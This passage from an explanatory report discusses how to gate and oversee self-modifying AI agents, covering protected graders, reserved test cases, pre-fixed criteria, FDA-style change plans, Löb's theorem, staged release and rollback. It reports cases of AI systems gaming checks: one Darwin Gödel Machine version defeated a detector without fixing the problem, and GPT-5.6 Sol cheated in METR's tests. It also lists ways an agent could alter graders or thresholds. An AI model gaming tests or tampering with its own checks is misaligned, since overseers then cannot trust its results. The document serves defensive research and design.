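The error level is a judgement about how harmful a useless update is compared with a missed improvement. The two permitted regressions, the list of critical cases, the one-point loss allowed in exchange for a saving and the limits on cost are also judgements. The ban on violations involves one too, because the choice of 300 runs determines how rare a violation must be before the company accepts a serious chance of missing it. Lonkar treats these margins as policy choices and suggests stricter ones for changes with greater consequences, such as access to payments or personal data.

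Experiments can show the trade-offs in setting a threshold. When Gao and colleagues gave their gate a larger error budget or a larger tolerated loss, it accepted more of the real improvements and more of the useless updates. As they loosened these limits, the final gain rose at first, then fell or levelled off. A company could look for the setting with the highest gain, but that setting depends on the proposer and the tasks.

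## Who applies the criteria, and how they may be changed

The expense company's rule is only useful if the agent can't interfere with it. An agent that could edit the expected outcomes, or lower a threshold after seeing its score, could pass without improving. Researchers have tried leaving the decision to a check outside the agent, letting the agent test itself under strict rules, and keeping any version that runs.

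### Three arrangements

Wu and colleagues place the acceptance decision outside the proposer's control. The proposer may change the model, the training procedure or the task code, but not what they call the protected verification layer. That layer contains the evaluator, the access to the hidden cases, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. It also checks that the version going into service is exactly the one it tested.

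In Wu and colleagues' image-recognition run, the accepted version later scored 77.4% on 12,804 images that had not been used in any decision, up from 65.4% for the starting model. The rejected version scored only 0.04 points above the incumbent, so rejecting it lost almost no accuracy. But the run does not show how well the protection works, because the proposer could only choose between learning rates and had no way to tamper with the gate. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an error budget cannot fix a badly chosen objective.

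In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights between periods of work on household tasks in ALFWorld. In each editing session, called a night, the agent studies its records, writes edits and requests tests. Software outside the agent runs the model with and without the edit on the same tasks and labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. It also refuses requests for 300 reserved tasks. The agent can request a single comparison on 256 of these. After that, it can run no more code and must decide whether to keep the edit.

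The agent kept one edit in four nights. It had found that about a third of its steps were wasted because its replies reached the length limit before it chose an action, so it changed one block of weights to shorten its replies. On separate tasks, its success rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain. On the fourth night, an edit seemed to help on practice tasks but brought no gain on the reserved ones, so the agent withdrew it.

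This is good evidence for reserving cases, but weak evidence for letting an agent decide whether to keep an edit. The instructions tell the agent to withdraw an edit that fails the final comparison, but nothing forces it to. An edit failed that comparison only twice, once on the fourth night and once with a smaller model that had never tested its edit. The agent withdrew the edit each time, but an agent that ignored bad results half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of withdrawing both.

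Fan and colleagues say their loop needs no human intervention, but they changed its measuring rules twice. On the first night, a test could include at most 32 tasks per version. From the second night on, short tests had to include at least 64. The agent found the edit it kept on the second night. The researchers made each change before the nights it applied to.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), the same model solves tasks and then rewrites its own harness. The system keeps any edit that changes only the harness, stays within a limit on new lines and completes a trial run. Software checks these conditions but doesn't compare scores. The table shows the average change on held-out tasks after five updates.

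| Model | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's first update added a routine that shortened the conversation history and could delete the user's requests. Tasks then took longer, which the model attributed to useless repetition, so it cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three updates. By the end, 31% of runs timed out, up from 6% at the start. A single comparison of the final harness with the original would have revealed the decline.

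Stronger models also made harmful updates. In a later stage, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. By chance, none of the old tasks replayed as a safeguard came from that category. Xu acknowledges that the system lacks an affordable way to validate each update.

The gains in these three studies are not comparable because the tasks and starting points differ. Even Xu, who gives the agent the most freedom, keeps the sandbox, acceptance check and scan for cheating where the agent can't modify them, and recommends that anyone deploying such a system do the same.

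### What the agent must not be able to change

| Outside the agent's reach | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Graders | An update raises the score by changing how the work is marked |
| Hidden cases | An update fits the stored answers and nothing else |
| Thresholds | A candidate that narrowly fails passes under a lower limit |
| Error budget | A reset gives useless candidates new chances to pass |
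| Decision record | Failed attempts disappear, and the next one looks like the first |

In a side experiment with their *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues scored each version on how well it prevented an agent from reporting tool use that had not happened. One version gamed this measure by defeating the detection method without fixing the underlying problem, and it scored highly. Such gaming was more frequent when the system could see the checking code, so hiding the code helps. It also helps to use a grader that reads the claims database instead of relying on the agent's own reports.

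The decision record should include rejected candidates, because the company needs them to check the gate. Gong and colleagues propose comparing the average risk of the accepted candidates with that of all the proposals, which is impossible if only acceptances are recorded. Suppose half of the proposals cause harm in 10% of tests and the other half in 30%, for an average of 20%. If the gate accepts only the riskier half, the average among accepted updates is 30%, so the gate is favouring harmful updates.

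### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

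The same runs therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of about 24 or more. METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so METR did not have to choose a rule after seeing the numbers. An acceptance gate also needs its rules fixed before anyone sees the results. If a company tests an update on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of passing a useless update, and then picks whichever measure favours the update, a useless update has a 23% chance of passing.

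Fan and colleagues fixed the tasks, the statistical test and its error level before their final evaluation. They added four more measures while the evaluation was running but before reading any results, and gave each its own error level.

An outside tester may not be able to publish an independent account of the results. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR.

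### Agreeing on changes in advance: the FDA's approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed system for approving updates before anyone has built them. An early proposal of this kind prompted Feng and colleagues' study of bio-creep. The manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

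Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the device on scans from new types of scanner. The plan would also state which scans to use for testing, how many strokes the new version must detect, and what happens if it fails. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits of retraining against risks such as worse results on older scanners.

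According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one. A significant change outside the plan still needs its own review. The stroke device's retraining plan, for example, would not cover diagnosing tumours as well. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

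The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

The expense company could write a similar plan that lets the agent revise its currency rules and the wording of its emails but not its payment limits. The comparison with medical devices is limited, though, because a device manufacturer can usually list the changes it expects, while a self-modifying agent is useful partly because it finds changes nobody anticipated. A narrow plan would block many of these changes, but a reviewer could learn little from a broad one about what the agent may become.

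The FDA is a separate authority with legal powers, whereas a company that applies its own acceptance criteria may be judging a product it wants to release. A stroke detector has a few measurable outputs, while an agent with access to files and payments can cause harm that no listed measure covers. An approved plan doesn't prevent bio-creep unless it limits the total loss of performance relative to a fixed reference.

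### Amending the suite, a threshold or a constraint

The company will sometimes need to change the criteria, when the travel policy changes or a grader turns out to be wrong. The agent may report the problem and suggest a correction, but someone else has to decide whether to adopt it. Gong and colleagues argue that a proposed update must not be able to modify or replace the authority that approves such changes.

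Whoever changes a criterion should write down a reason that would apply even if no candidate update were waiting. "The new policy excludes minibars" is such a reason, but "the candidate failed by one case" is not.

The company should then test both versions of the agent against both versions of the criteria. Suppose a new grader is more lenient about missing receipts, and the scores are as follows.

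| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 | 86 |
| Candidate | 78 | 84 |

Comparing the incumbent's score of 80 last month with the candidate's 84 this month would show a gain of 4 points. But when both systems are scored by the same grader, whether old or new, the candidate is 2 points worse, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the change of grader. Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring to separate changes in the system from changes in the evaluator.

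Finally, a verdict reached under an old rule must not carry over to a new one. Wu and colleagues state that a certificate issued under one rule doesn't authorise a change to that rule. Suppose a candidate ends its test with evidence of 12, below the required 20, and the company then lowers the threshold to 10. The company should not accept the candidate based on its old results, because they may have influenced the choice of threshold. It needs to retest the candidate on fresh cases and count the new test against the same error budget.

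Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* lets a machine replace the goal it uses to judge changes only if it can prove that the new goal is better according to the old one. This prevents arbitrary changes, but it can preserve mistakes. For example, if a company's expense grader wrongly approves minibar charges, it would score a corrected replacement as worse, so the company has to judge the correction by its travel policy instead.

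### Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A system that could prove its successors safe might not need an outside authority to apply the criteria. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a logical problem with such proofs.

Suppose a machine reasons in a formal theory *T*, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof, and acts only if *T* proves the action safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. For every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", *T* must therefore prove

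$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,$$

where □φ means "*T* proves φ".

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that *T* can prove this implication only if it can prove φ. If *T* proved the implication for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including paying all claims twice. A sound theory can't prove that, so the machine can't justify the successor in this way.

The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory may be able to prove a weaker one sound. But that successor can approve only a successor of its own with a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the last. The obstacle applies to proofs the machine has not yet seen, not to finished proofs, which it can check line by line.

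One reply is to replace certainty with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) shows that a system of probabilities can describe itself correctly up to an arbitrarily small error. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that learns to rely on its own future beliefs. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and a system can trust its successor's beliefs about mathematics without knowing that the successor's actions will be safe.

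Another reply is that a gate doesn't need such a proof. Wu and colleagues' gate accepts candidates based on test results and never approves its own replacement, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The drawback is that people must decide whether the gate is sound. Testing also gets harder as the systems improve. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) notes related obstacles when agents try to verify, or safely delegate to, more capable successors.

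### Human approval and staged release

People can't carefully review every update that a busy agent makes. Tayebati and colleagues' system kept about 78 rules per run. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 13 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading closely long before the end.

Gong and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards for updates that affect more of the system, last longer or can spread further. For the expense agent, the gate might accept changes to email wording automatically, but a person would have to approve any change to payment rules, permissions or the way the agent writes updates. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to which updates need approval. The update that made some GAIA2 tasks impossible was limited to 100 new lines, and GPT-5.6 Luna did much of its damage by reducing how much history the harness kept.

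After approval, the company can begin with shadow execution, where the candidate processes live claims but its decisions have no effect. This can reveal errors on current claims, but not how employees will respond to the new decisions. The company can then let the candidate's decisions take effect on a small share of claims.

Suppose the candidate pays one claim in 500 twice, and the company receives 10,000 claims a month. If the candidate handled 5% of the claims, it would make about one double payment in the first month, with a 63% chance of at least one. In a full release, it would make about 20. The small release limits the damage only if someone checks for double payments and can stop the candidate quickly.

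### What rollback can't undo

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after an update causes harm. It works best when the company has saved the whole configuration and knows which later changes depended on the faulty one. Suppose a bad rule led the agent to write notes about which hotels never need receipts. Deleting the rule leaves those notes in memory, and a later update may turn them into a new rule. Restoring everything from before the bad rule would remove the notes, but also any useful updates made since.

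Gong and colleagues recommend linking each accepted update to its source, its test results and anything later derived from it. After a failure, the company can isolate those derived parts, retest them, and check whether the problem returns once the agent resumes modifying itself. A good safety score right after rollback does not show that the problem is fixed, because the cause may remain in a part that the tests did not use.

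Restoring the old version of a system cannot undo some effects outside the software. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a power-grid controller adopts an unsafe policy, and restoring the old policy does not stop a cascade of failures already under way. If an update to the expense agent has exposed employees' bank details, restoring the old version can stop further leaks, but the company still has to warn those employees and help them protect their accounts. An update that could have such effects needs a person's approval before its first live trial.
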